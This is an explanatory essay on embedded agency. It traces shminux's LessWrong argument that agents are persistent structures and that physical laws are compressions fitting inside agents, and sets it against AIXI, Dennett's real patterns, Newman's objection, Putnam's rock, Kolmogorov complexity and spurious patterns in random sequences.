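# Embedded agency from minimal assumptions: identifying an agent as a persistent structure without presupposing space, time or matter

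## The question and the assumptions behind it

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents, since each consists of the same stuff as its surroundings. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its environment, receives observations from it and sends actions back. Research on embedded agency examines how choosing, modelling and knowing change when the agent is treated as part of its environment. One approach assumes little more than that something exists and that an all-knowing observer could pick out some lasting structures in it. The aim is to get from there to agents and physical laws without first assuming space, time or matter.

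The approach comes from "What are brains?", a June 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The questioner started from the view that reality contains no things. On this view, when people speak of "the government" or "the weather" as an object, they have only given a process a noun. A child does the same when it turns a swirl of sensations into a ball. Philosophers call this reification. But the explanation includes a mind that does the reifying. The mind is something a brain does, the brain is a configuration of chemicals, the chemicals are atoms, and the atoms are patterns in whatever quantum theory describes. Each stage of the explanation introduces another object. If objects are products of a brain's interpretation, then so is the brain, because it is also an object. The account therefore relies on what it was meant to explain.

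A common response is that things belong to the map, which is somebody's representation, while the territory exists whether or not anybody maps it. The questioner thought that this only moved the difficulty, because every map is part of the territory, and the distinction between map and territory is itself drawn on a map. Someone outside a situation can divide it into objects without this circularity, but an embedded agent is always part of the situation it divides.

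### Dualistic and embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and cannot store a full model of it. She is made of parts that both she and the world can alter. Her decision is itself a fact about the world, so she does not have a function from actions to outcomes as Alexei does.

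Alexei corresponds exactly to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and weights each by 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it, so simpler environments count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

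All of those environments are computable and AIXI is not, so AIXI cannot exist in any of the worlds it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this sort dualistic. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Hutter himself co-wrote with Wyeth in 2025, similarly describes the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it selects actions. In a real machine, events in the environment can overwrite the policy, as when a hammer blow damages the machine.

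Embedded agents, on Demski and Garrabrant's account, have four marks:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

The marks depend on one another. An agent can improve itself only because it has parts. An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, which would make it unclear which events count as that agent's output.

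Later formal work has removed some of the dualism while keeping the channels. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which applies one simplicity-weighted distribution to the agent's actions and percepts, so the same rules must account for both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour. Such an agent predicts both its actions and its percepts, and must resolve uncertainty about itself and its surroundings.

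*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models of three things: the environment (which observations follow from given actions), the agent (which actions follow from given observations), and the joint process in which the two interact. The joint model can be far smaller than the environment model. In one example, the environment model needs infinitely many states and the joint model only finitely many, because the agent never repeats a single action long enough to distinguish the remaining states. All three constructions start from a given set of possible actions and a given set of possible observations, so they presuppose the boundary between agent and environment.

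Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in dropping assumptions, in a 2012 proposal that Wyeth and Hutter summarise. In the proposal's most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence.

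### From existence to physical law

The user shminux's reply to the LessWrong question assumes even less, since it has no machine or tape, but it does rely on an imaginary observer, Laplace's demon. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), Laplace described an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the positions of all beings at one instant, and that can analyse these data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intelligence, and that it would know both the past and the future. Laplace's version presupposes instants, positions and forces. The demon in shminux's reply cannot presuppose these, so here the name means an observer outside the world who knows its complete state, in whatever terms a complete description would use.

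The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Assumption: something exists, and we are a small part of it.
2. Assumption: Laplace's demon could identify us as persistent features of the world. The contrast is with Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form by a chance fluctuation and dissolve again at once. Time has not yet entered the argument, and neither has any other familiar notion. There are only structures that an outside observer could identify.
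3. Inference: the world is predictable from inside. If some of the structures are agents, then a tiny part of the world must contain some relevant large-scale features of the whole. "Tiny" means a small subset and does not mean small in space, because the argument has not introduced space.
4. Inference: the world is lossily compressible to an extreme degree. A description far shorter than the world can keep some of its features, drop the rest and still be useful. By "useful" shminux means that the description fits into an agent and that one could trace the agent's use of it.
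5. Definition: physical laws are the compressions that fit inside agents. A bacterium has the rule of following a sugar gradient upwards. Human physicists have quantum field theory, which predicts the mass of the Higgs boson from other measurements. The laws of different agents are compatible with one another, but they are not unique.

shminux infers internal predictability from the presence of agents, but also calls it a very strong assumption because it excludes a great many possible worlds. The inference also needs a premise that is not numbered separately, namely that some of the persistent features are agents, since a rock persists too. In another comment, shminux defines an embedded agent as a subsystem with a coarse model of the world, a set of goals for the world, and some way of interacting with what lies outside the subsystem. In the reply's closing summary, however, shminux infers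 the compressibility of the world directly from our persistence, without mentioning models or goals. There are therefore two arguments for compressibility, one from persistence and one from agency.

The definition of physical law used in the exchange comes from shminux's earlier *Physics has laws, the Universe might not* (2018), which calls a universe predictable if an observer inside it can infer its state at some future time with an accuracy the observer finds acceptable. Laws are then reusable models that form part of the observer. "Rock falls when let go" is already a model, and it becomes a law when it works again in similar but slightly different cases. A more refined law of the same kind is that unsupported objects accelerate downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared. On these definitions, a universe has laws for an observer exactly when the observer can predict it. The 2018 definition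 refers to future times, but the 2023 argument cannot presuppose time, so it redefines predictability as a relation between a part of the world and the whole.

This is how shminux answers the puzzle about brains. The claim that brains exist as reifications of brains probably means that the world is predictable from inside. The demon could pick out a persistent structure even if nobody inside the world had a word for it. That structure contains a compressed description of its surroundings, and "brain" is one of the entries in the description.

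### Two meanings of "identify"

That answer uses "identify" for something the demon does, but the questioner was asking about something brains do. An agent can satisfy one condition without the other.

In the outside sense, an agent is identifiable if an observer with a complete description of the world can pick it out. *Position* (2025), a paper about whether agents built from language models meet the usual conditions of agency, says this requires clear criteria for what counts as the agent and a way to determine whether a given system meets them. An observer must also be able to distinguish the agent causally from its environment and from other agents, and to recognise the same agent at a later time. A demon who knows everything can fully check whether a system meets the criteria, but still needs the criteria themselves, and a critic may suspect that they bring back the notion of a thing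 that the argument was supposed to explain.

An agent identifies itself in the inside sense if it can tell which part of the world described by its own model is itself. This is self-location. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which agents can be identified in the outside sense but not the inside sense. Two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences. The demon's description contains both robots and the demon can tell them apart, but neither robot has any evidence about which one it is. In the simpler case of the bacterium, the demon may be able to pick it out, but the bacterium's rule for following sugar doesn't represent the bacterium itself.

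The assumption that we are persistent features of the world uses only the outside sense. Internal predictability takes the inside view, because it concerns what a part of the world contains. But it does not require self-location either, since a part could hold a good model of the rest of the world that leaves out the part itself. A reader's comment under shminux's 2018 post makes a similar distinction about laws. Suppose a short computation produces a universe that looks random. The computation is a compact law for everything in that universe when viewed from outside, but anyone inside would find nothing resembling a law of nature.

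### Structure, short descriptions and lossy compression

In the simplest sense, something has structure if one can describe it without listing every item in it. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, illustrates this with two strings of thirty binary digits. One repeats 01 throughout, so the instruction "Print '01' 15 times" reproduces it. The other, 011010010110101111010101000101, has no such evident rule, and the obvious way to communicate it is to write it out in full.

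Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts, counting any input the program needs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the standard examples. A string of 10,000 ones has very low complexity, since a program only has to contain the digit and the number of repetitions. The first n digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A string from n tosses of a fair coin almost always has a complexity of about n, because the shortest program consists of little more than the string itself and an instruction to print it.

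A counting argument explains the last case. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, but fewer than 2<sup>n−k</sup> descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2<sup>k</sup> can have such a description. For k = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Most strings therefore have no structure that would allow a shorter description.

The measure depends on the programming language, but a compiler of fixed length can translate programs from one general-purpose language into another, so a string's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, however long the string is. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can be larger than the difference in complexity between two strings of thirty digits, so Wheeler's pair is best taken as an illustration. There is also no general procedure for calculating K(x). A search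 can find shorter and shorter descriptions, but in general nobody can tell whether the latest one is close to the shortest.

Kolmogorov complexity concerns lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original. Lossy compression gives up exact recovery for a much shorter description. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, an exact record of 1,000 tosses needs about 470 bits, fewer than 1,000 because the bias makes some sequences far likelier than others. The statement "independent tosses, nine heads in ten" is much shorter. It can't reproduce the original sequence, but it is enough to bet on the next toss. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a related way of splitting a string into a structural part, which is a model of the string, and a random part, which supplies whatever the model leaves open. For the coin, the bias is structural and the particular order of heads and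 tails is random.

Scientific laws often work the same way. Wheeler's example is the law of the pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g), which gives the time T of a full swing from the length l and the strength of gravity g. It ignores friction, drag and the effect of wide swings on the timing, so no actual pendulum follows it perfectly. Which details a description can omit depends on what someone wants from it, so shminux refers to compression that is useful to an agent.

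Wheeler defends a theory of natural laws that resembles shminux's. The idea goes back to the physicist Ernst Mach, who in 1894 called natural laws "concise, abridged description". In Wheeler's version, a law of nature is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all the data about the universe. Such laws would be lossless, and they would hold whether or not anyone found them. Scientists cannot survey the whole universe, so they often settle for lossy laws like that of the pendulum. By contrast, shminux leaves open whether the universe has any laws of its own, and uses the word "law" only for models inside observers.

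## What makes a structure identifiable

A complete description of a world need not mention any structure in it. Suppose a world consists of black and white dots on a grid. A list of every dot's colour describes this world completely without mentioning a stripe or a border. To pick out a stripe, Laplace's demon needs terms in which to write the list and a rule for deciding which collections of dots count as structures. shminux assumes the demon has both.

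### Patterns as savings in description

The best-known rule of this kind comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), an essay on whether beliefs are real. The essay begins with a simpler case, six printed frames of dots labelled A to F. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along every row, so a frame without noise would show five black bars. The program also added random noise in varying amounts. The bars are almost perfect in frame D and still visible in frames A and C, which have 25% noise. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from random dots.

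Dennett then considers how many bits it takes to send a frame. The bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn, takes 900 bits for any frame. Frame D can be sent in far fewer bits by giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions. Frame F has so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

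That last condition matters even in this small example. Specifying the position of one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions is shorter than the 900-bit map only if it has fewer than about ninety entries. If a quarter of the dots in frame A are wrong, the list has 225 entries and takes 2,250 bits. With a better code, the sender numbers all the ways of choosing 225 dots out of 900 and sends only the number of the actual set, which takes about 725 bits. The bars in frame A therefore count as a pattern, but a sender who knew only the plain list would find no saving.

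Dennett argues that naming the frames and sending a single letter would be cheating, because a system of description has to cover every possible frame. There are 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames, so the longest names would need as many bits as the bit map.

The criterion suits the demon because it requires neither an observer nor time. Dennett still links patterns loosely to observers, because he regards a pattern as something that could in principle be recognised. People see the bars easily in print, but would probably miss them in the same data written as hexadecimal digits. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people cannot, and a demon that could try every description would find all of them.

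The demon would usually find more than one pattern in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for only 5% errors. Both do better than chance, and Jones may earn just as much because his predictions take less work. Dennett sees no need to say that only one of the patterns is real. If agents are patterns in this sense, the demon may find several overlapping candidates for the same agent, with slightly different boundaries.

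Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on in the previous step, stays as it was if exactly two were, and is off otherwise. A glider is a shape of five cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four steps. It is natural to say that one glider has crossed the grid, even though the cells themselves don't move.

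Unlike the bars, recognising gliders saves computation rather than shortening an exact description. The starting grid and the rule fix every later cell, so they already describe this world's history briefly and exactly without mentioning gliders. Dennett imagines a huge arrangement of cells that plays chess. Someone who recognises it as a chess player can guess its next move without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, though a demon with unlimited computing power would not need this shortcut.

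### To exist is to be a real pattern

James Ladyman and Don Ross extended Dennett's idea from beliefs to everything that science describes. Their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) contains the slogan "There are no things. Structure is all there is." In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that to exist is to be a real pattern, which means being indispensable to generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves. Atoms, galaxies and people all qualify. Ladyman and Ross do not assume that the patterns are made of objects at some bottom level. Ladyman finds the Game of Life misleading partly because its cells are such a level. He also objects that its gliders show up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept an object when several independent kinds of measurement point to it.

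McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes Ladyman and Ross's full definition of a real pattern. The pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed. It must also have an encoding with less "logical depth" than the bit map, where logical depth is roughly the time a shortest program takes to compute its output. The last condition, which Ladyman and Ross added to limit the number of real patterns, is that no physically possible device can predict the same pattern from another real pattern of lower depth.

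McAllister objects that "physically possible" relies on current physics, and so assumes some knowledge of which structures the world contains. The objection is especially strong here because physical laws come last in shminux's argument, as compressions inside agents, so the demon cannot use them at the start to decide which structures are there.

McAllister's more general argument starts from the fact that any data set is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in one set of sea heights: a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator from the earth's rotation, a difference of 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka from uneven gravity, and smaller variations from tides and currents. Each pattern leaves a different remainder. McAllister argues that neither prediction nor compression separates real patterns from bogus ones. A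 pattern with a real cause may compress the data best in one experiment but do worse than a bogus pattern in another with different background noise. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

This conclusion is too strong for the demon. The demon must describe the whole world, so the background cannot vary from one experiment to another. Subtracting most arbitrary patterns from the data leaves a remainder as complicated as the original, so including them makes the description longer. The demon can therefore reject them without choosing a noise threshold. McAllister would reply that a saving in bits does not show what caused the data. This is true, but shminux's argument has not yet used causes either. Short regularities also turn up in random data, which is a separate problem.

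### Newman's objection

The demon can measure savings only if it already has a list of items and the relations between them. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about it.

Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other.

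1. A relation on a collection is just a set of pairs, namely the pairs of things that stand in the relation.
2. Every set of pairs exists, whether or not anyone has a word for it.
3. Take any structure W with n members and any collection of n things. Match the things one to one with the members of W, and select the pairs of things whose counterparts are related in W.
4. By premises 1 and 2, the selected pairs are a relation on the collection, and this relation has structure W.
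5. So the statement "some relation gives these things structure W" is true of any n things. It conveys only how many there are.

A coin, a lake, a song and a tax have nothing in common, but they form six pairs. A relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible relations, ignoring direction and relations of a thing to itself. One of them consists of coin–lake, lake–song, song–tax and tax–coin, which makes the four things a ring. Another consists of coin–lake, coin–song and coin–tax, which makes them a star with the coin at its centre. The 64 relations include every shape that lines between four dots can form, so any four things form a ring under some relation. Someone who learns only that four things do so has learned nothing about them except their number.

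A star relation need not be fictitious, in the sense of being no more than a list of pairs. Newman's own example is also a star, with one object called *a* and three called α, β and γ, and the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly the right pairs. This relation is trivial, but to exclude trivial relations we would have to know which relations are important, and under Russell's theory we can know only which things the relations connect. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

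The argument does not affect statements about a definite relation, such as "These four people form a ring by acquaintance", which may well be false. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of structural knowledge. If the relations are left entirely open, the knowledge reduces to the number of objects. If the knowledge singles out a particular structure, it covers how the objects are related and leaves out only which object is which. The demon is in this second, better position only if its complete description comes with definite relations, and letting the description use "whatever terms" are needed does not settle whether it does.

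Ladyman and Ross instead reject premise 1, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007). They hold that the world's structure is modal, so it includes what would happen in other circumstances as well as which things are in fact related. This blocks the argument, but the demon must then know more than how the world actually is.

### Natural properties

David Lewis accepted something close to what Newman found absurd. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties are natural, in that sharing them makes things objectively alike. Green is far more natural than grue, which applies to things that are green and first observed before a chosen date, or blue and not observed before it. Sider goes further in *Writing the Book of the World*, holding that the world has a privileged description, so that even logical vocabulary can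 match the world's structure well or badly.

If only natural relations count, Newman's argument fails at step 4. The set of pairs that makes a ring of the coin, the lake, the song and the tax still exists, but it need not correspond to any natural relation. Newman foresaw this kind of defence and pointed out that it requires evidence that some structures do not correspond to any relation of the favoured class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports William Demopoulos's objection that scientific theories can make significant claims about relations that are not natural.

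That second objection is serious for anyone looking for agents. Lewis's perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and being a bacterium is not one of them. Lewis allowed other properties to be natural to a degree, depending on how long their definitions are in perfectly natural terms. Whether a bacterium stands out then depends again on the length of a description, although the language is now determined by the world. The starting assumption has also grown from "something exists" to "something exists and has a privileged vocabulary". Lewis and Sider would consider the larger assumption well supported, but it is no longer minimal.

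### Putnam's rock

Newman's argument uses a free choice of relation. Hilary Putnam obtained a similar result in *Representation and Reality* (1988) from a free choice of how to group physical states. He was arguing against the theory that to have a mind is to run the right program. Chalmers reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

1. A finite automaton is a set of states with a rule for which state follows which. A physical system implements it if some mapping from physical states to the automaton's states makes the physical changes mirror the formal ones.
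2. An ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it.
3. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Call the rock's total states during the first minute s<sub>1</sub>, those during the second s<sub>2</sub>, and so on. By premise 2, these groups do not overlap.
4. Any collection of physical states counts as a physical state. So let *a* be "s<sub>1</sub> or s<sub>3</sub> or s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>", and let *b* be "s<sub>2</sub> or s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>".
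5. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock now passes through ABABABA, so it implements the automaton that alternates between A and B.
6. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input.

If an agent is a system that goes through a certain process, the demon could apparently find that agent in every rock. Petroncini notes in a short LessWrong post that a computer's mapping from voltages to bits is fixed before any program runs, whereas Putnam has to know the sequence ABABABA before he can group the rock's states.

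Chalmers's main reply is that a real implementation must go from *a* to *b* whenever it is in *a*, including in circumstances that never arise. Slightly different light on the rock could have put it into a state that belongs to neither group. An automaton may also have states C and D that it doesn't visit on this run, and Putnam's construction doesn't specify what the rock would do in those.

Chalmers shows, however, that this demand is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each state of the system is then a pair of a clock reading and a dial setting. One dial setting can represent the actual run, and others can represent runs that start from unvisited states. Each pair leads reliably to the next, so the system meets the counterfactual demand for every automaton without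 input. For automata with inputs, adding a complete record of the inputs has a similar effect. For example, a device that always outputs zero, combined with a dial and such a record, also implements a device that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

To exclude these cases, Chalmers uses automata whose states have many components, each changing by its own rule. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex automaton. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, points out that Chalmers did not fully endorse the requirement of separate regions, calling it only the easiest way to make the components independent.

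The reply works well for ordinary physical objects. It works less well for the demon, because separate regions presuppose space or some other division of the world into parts, and quantum theory permits many such divisions of the same whole. Facts about what would have happened also presuppose laws. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) considers only what actually happens, and argues that over a limited time every open system still goes through the same sequence of states as any given automaton running its program. A description of only the actual world includes that sequence but not what would have happened otherwise.

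Scott Aaronson's "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011) replies without relying on such alternatives. It considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. A player using the waterfall would have to encode each position as a state of the water and decode a later state as a move. Aaronson's test is whether a program with access to the waterfall could choose moves with less computation than the best program without it. He expects no saving, which would mean that the encoding and decoding do all the computation. Putnam's rock fails in the same way, because reading an automaton's state off the rock requires first working out what that state is.

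This seems the best of the replies for large computations, because it explains what is wrong with the mapping without declaring some physical states unnatural. It helps little with small ones. Deciding whether a minute is odd or even takes almost no computation, so the computation the mapping requires can't show that the rock fails to alternate. The amount of computation also matters only to users with limited resources. A demon with unlimited resources needs another reason to penalize a mapping, and the obvious one is that a complicated mapping takes many bits to write down.

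### Which language the bits are in

Counting bits requires a language, and the choice between two general-purpose languages can change the count by up to a fixed constant. This is the invariance theorem. If K<sub>U</sub>(x) and K<sub>V</sub>(x) are the Kolmogorov complexities of a string x in the languages U and V, then

|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c for every x.

Putting an interpreter for V in front of a V program turns it into a U program, and an interpreter for U does the reverse, so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

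The theorem doesn't limit c. For example, an ordinary language U can be turned into a language V in which the program "1" prints Dennett's noisy frame F, and any program that begins with 0 runs the rest of its text as a U program. V is fully general and adds at most one bit to the description of any other string, but it describes F, which looks like pure noise, in one bit. The theorem still holds because an interpreter for V written in U has to contain F, which makes c around 900 bits. Dennett's rule that a system must cover every possible frame doesn't exclude V, since V covers them all.

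The theorem does give a useful test for comparing two particular languages. If a description in U saves more than c bits over the bit map, then V also has a description shorter than the bit map, and the structure is a pattern in both languages. The bars in frame A save at most about 175 bits, before counting the bits needed to state the rule. An interpreter between two practical programming languages can easily be longer than that, so the theorem cannot guarantee that frame A has a pattern in both. A bacterium contains billions of atoms in a highly regular arrangement, so the choice between ordinary languages would make no practical difference to it. Recurrence also helps, because a block of 900 dots that appears a thousand times has to be described in full only once, which saves bits on every later copy.

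None of this rules out a language designed for the purpose. If the world is finite, its complete description is one long string, and a single bit encodes all of it in some language. Requiring the simplest language leads to a regress, because simplicity is measured relative to a language, so comparing the simplicity of languages takes another language. Appealing to natural properties would end the regress, but with the drawback already described.

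### Using objects to explain objects

The questioner in "What are brains?" asked when the explanation would stop using objects to explain how the impression of objects arises. The accounts above all start with items of some kind: dots for Dennett, things to count for Newman, and total states of a rock for Putnam. Shiller describes a version of functionalism, the view that a mind consists in how its parts work together, that requires those parts to be coherent entities apart from their roles. A critic could fairly say that these accounts assume objects in order to derive them.

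The original circle was narrower than this. It arose because brains were supposed to produce all objects, including brains, by interpretation. Dennett's criterion involves neither brains nor interpretation. A glider has a short description whether or not anything in the grid can describe it, and the cells it depends on are not gliders. An account of brains as patterns in simpler items is therefore not circular, though it leaves those items unexplained. Ladyman and Ross would treat the items as further patterns and deny that the series has to end. This avoids basic objects, but every description still contains items.

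The demon lets us say that a structure exists before any agent has noticed it, but does not explain how an agent comes to notice one. Gładziejewski (2025) addresses this question in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* by combining Dennett's patterns with the theory that minds work by prediction. Such a theory can start with a brain because the demon's description is supposed to have already supplied one.

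Ladyman doubts that a description of the whole universe at every scale is relevant to theories that people could test or use. Scientists are inside the universe and cannot include complete descriptions of themselves in their models, so he and Ross define real patterns relative to perspectives from which something could make the predictions. The demon has no such perspective, so something else has to determine its choice of language. Two demons with the same complete knowledge but different languages could disagree about whether a small structure exists, and the assumption that something exists gives neither a reason to change languages.

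## Patterns in a world of pure chance

Even random data contain regularities, so an observer in a world without laws would still find patterns. shminux hoped that such patterns might be enough, and *Physics has laws, the Universe might not* asks whether one could start from a sequence of random numbers and get somewhere "just by finding spurious patterns in the sequence". If so, observers could have laws, in the sense of reusable models, in a universe without any.

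### A universe of sorted numbers

shminux tried this in June 2018 with a toy universe of 1,024 random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At first a number's position in the list served as its time. To look for order, shminux calculated the power spectrum, which shows how strongly a series fluctuates at each frequency, from slow swings to rapid jitter. Averaged over about 10,000 runs, it was flat, as one would expect when no number has anything to do with the next.

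shminux then argued that the numbers need not come in that order for an observer inside. People often identify the direction of time with the growth of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. The toy universe has no entropy, so shminux used size as a substitute and let larger numbers come later, which means sorting the list. For an observer who lives through the sorted list, the only quantity in the universe always increases. shminux admitted that predicting this increase is almost tautological, and subtracted the upward trend to see what was left. The remaining fluctuations had a power that fell with frequency f as about 1/f<sup>1.86</sup>, so doubling the frequency divided the power by about 3.6. Numbers from physical noise gave much the same result as numbers from a computer's generator. shminux could not explain the exponent and asked readers for help.

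The gaps between neighbouring numbers explain it. The 1,024 numbers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,025 nearly independent gaps. A number's deviation from the trend is the sum of the differences between each earlier gap and the average gap, so the deviations form a random walk. Because the gaps must add up to 1, the walk has to return to zero at the end. The continuous version of such a walk is called a Brownian bridge. The deviations are typically largest in the middle of the list, at about 0.016, or sixteen average gaps.

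The individual steps of this walk have a flat spectrum. Adding them up divides the power at each frequency by 4 sin²(πk/N), where N is the number of gaps and k is the number of complete cycles in the series. The walk's spectrum is therefore

P<sub>k</sub> = σ² / (4 sin²(πk/N)),

where σ² measures the variation of the gaps. At low frequencies the sine nearly equals πk/N, so the power falls as 1/k², the usual 1/f² of a random walk. At the highest frequency, k = N/2, the formula gives about two and a half times as much power as the 1/f² law would, because the list samples the walk only at separate points. The spectrum flattens there, which lowers the exponent of any straight line through the whole plot. Fitting such a line to the formula gives an exponent of about 1.80 if all frequencies count equally, and about 1.95 if the fit uses only the lower half of them. shminux's 1.86 lies between the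 two.

Physicists already knew this spectrum. In *Theoretical derivation of 1/f noise in quantum chaos*, Faleiro, Gómez and colleagues treated the ordered energy levels of a quantum system as a series in time and removed the trend, just as shminux did with the sorted numbers. In systems whose classical counterparts move regularly, the spacings between levels behave like independent random numbers, and the formula above fits well. In chaotic systems the spacings depend on one another, and the spectrum falls only as 1/f. The 1/f² spectrum therefore appears when successive gaps are unrelated. In *Nonperturbative theory of power spectrum in complex systems*, Riser, Osipov and Kanzieper (2019) proved that for any sequence with independent, identically distributed gaps, the spectrum depends only on the variance of the gaps and the length of the sequence.

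The order in the toy universe came from the sorting. There are 1,024! ways to arrange 1,024 numbers, so recording the original arrangement takes about 8,770 bits, and sorting discards that information. If the original positions were facts about the world, a complete description has to include those bits. If the world is just an unordered collection of numbers, sorting loses nothing, but ascending order is no more a feature of that world than any other order.

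The rule "the next number will be larger" also cannot fail, because the sorting moves any number that would have broken it to an earlier place in the list. Its success is therefore not evidence of a law, though it would have been overwhelming evidence if the numbers had arrived in ascending order without being sorted.

One reader objected to using position in the sorted list as time, since the same amount of time then passes between neighbouring numbers, however far apart they are. If time were the size of the number instead, the universe would follow a perfectly straight line, with no fluctuations to analyse. The toy universe also contains no observer. shminux had asked how part of the sequence could represent an observer and how a law could be part of that observer. The experiment leaves both questions open, since shminux did the sorting from outside.

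### Patterns that every world contains

Calude and Svozil (2019), in *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds*, looked for regularities that require no rearrangement. They model a world as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, in which everything, including any observer, consists of digits. Their main mathematical tool is Bartel van der Waerden's 1927 theorem. For any number of colours r and any length k, there is a number N such that every colouring of the integers from 1 to N with r colours gives some k equally spaced integers the same colour. In every infinite binary sequence, then, at least one of the two digits appears, for every k, at some k equally spaced positions.

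With two colours and runs of three, N is 9. Eight digits are not enough, because the string 00110011 has 0s at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6 and 1s at positions 3, 4, 7 and 8, and neither set includes three equally spaced positions. Adding a 0 as the ninth digit produces 0s at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 produces 1s at positions 7, 8 and 9.

The same is true of all 512 strings of nine digits. To see why, try to build a string without three equally spaced equal digits, and suppose that position 5 holds a 0. (If it holds a 1, swap all the digits.)

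1. Positions 4 and 6 cannot both hold 0, because positions 4, 5 and 6 would then match.
2. If positions 4 and 6 both hold 1, position 2 must hold 0 to avoid a match at 2, 4 and 6, and position 8 must hold 0 to avoid one at 4, 6 and 8. But then positions 2, 5 and 8 all hold 0.
3. Otherwise one of them holds 0 and the other 1. Let position 4 hold the 0, since the other case is its mirror image. Avoiding matches then puts a 1 at position 3 (because of 3, 4, 5), a 0 at 9 (3, 6, 9), a 1 at 1 (1, 5, 9), a 1 at 7 (5, 7, 9), a 0 at 2 (1, 2, 3) and a 0 at 8 (6, 7, 8). Positions 2, 5 and 8 again all hold 0.

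Guaranteeing a longer run requires a much longer string. It takes 35 digits to guarantee a run of four, 178 for a run of five and 1,132 for a run of six. The length alone guarantees the pattern, whatever the digits represent and however they arose.

Calude and Svozil call such patterns spurious. They take the definition from *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016), which defines a correlation as spurious if it appears in randomly generated data. Calude and Longo wanted a definition that did not depend on any scientific theory. They reasoned that chance alone determines the values in such data, so a correlation among them gives no reliable information about later values.

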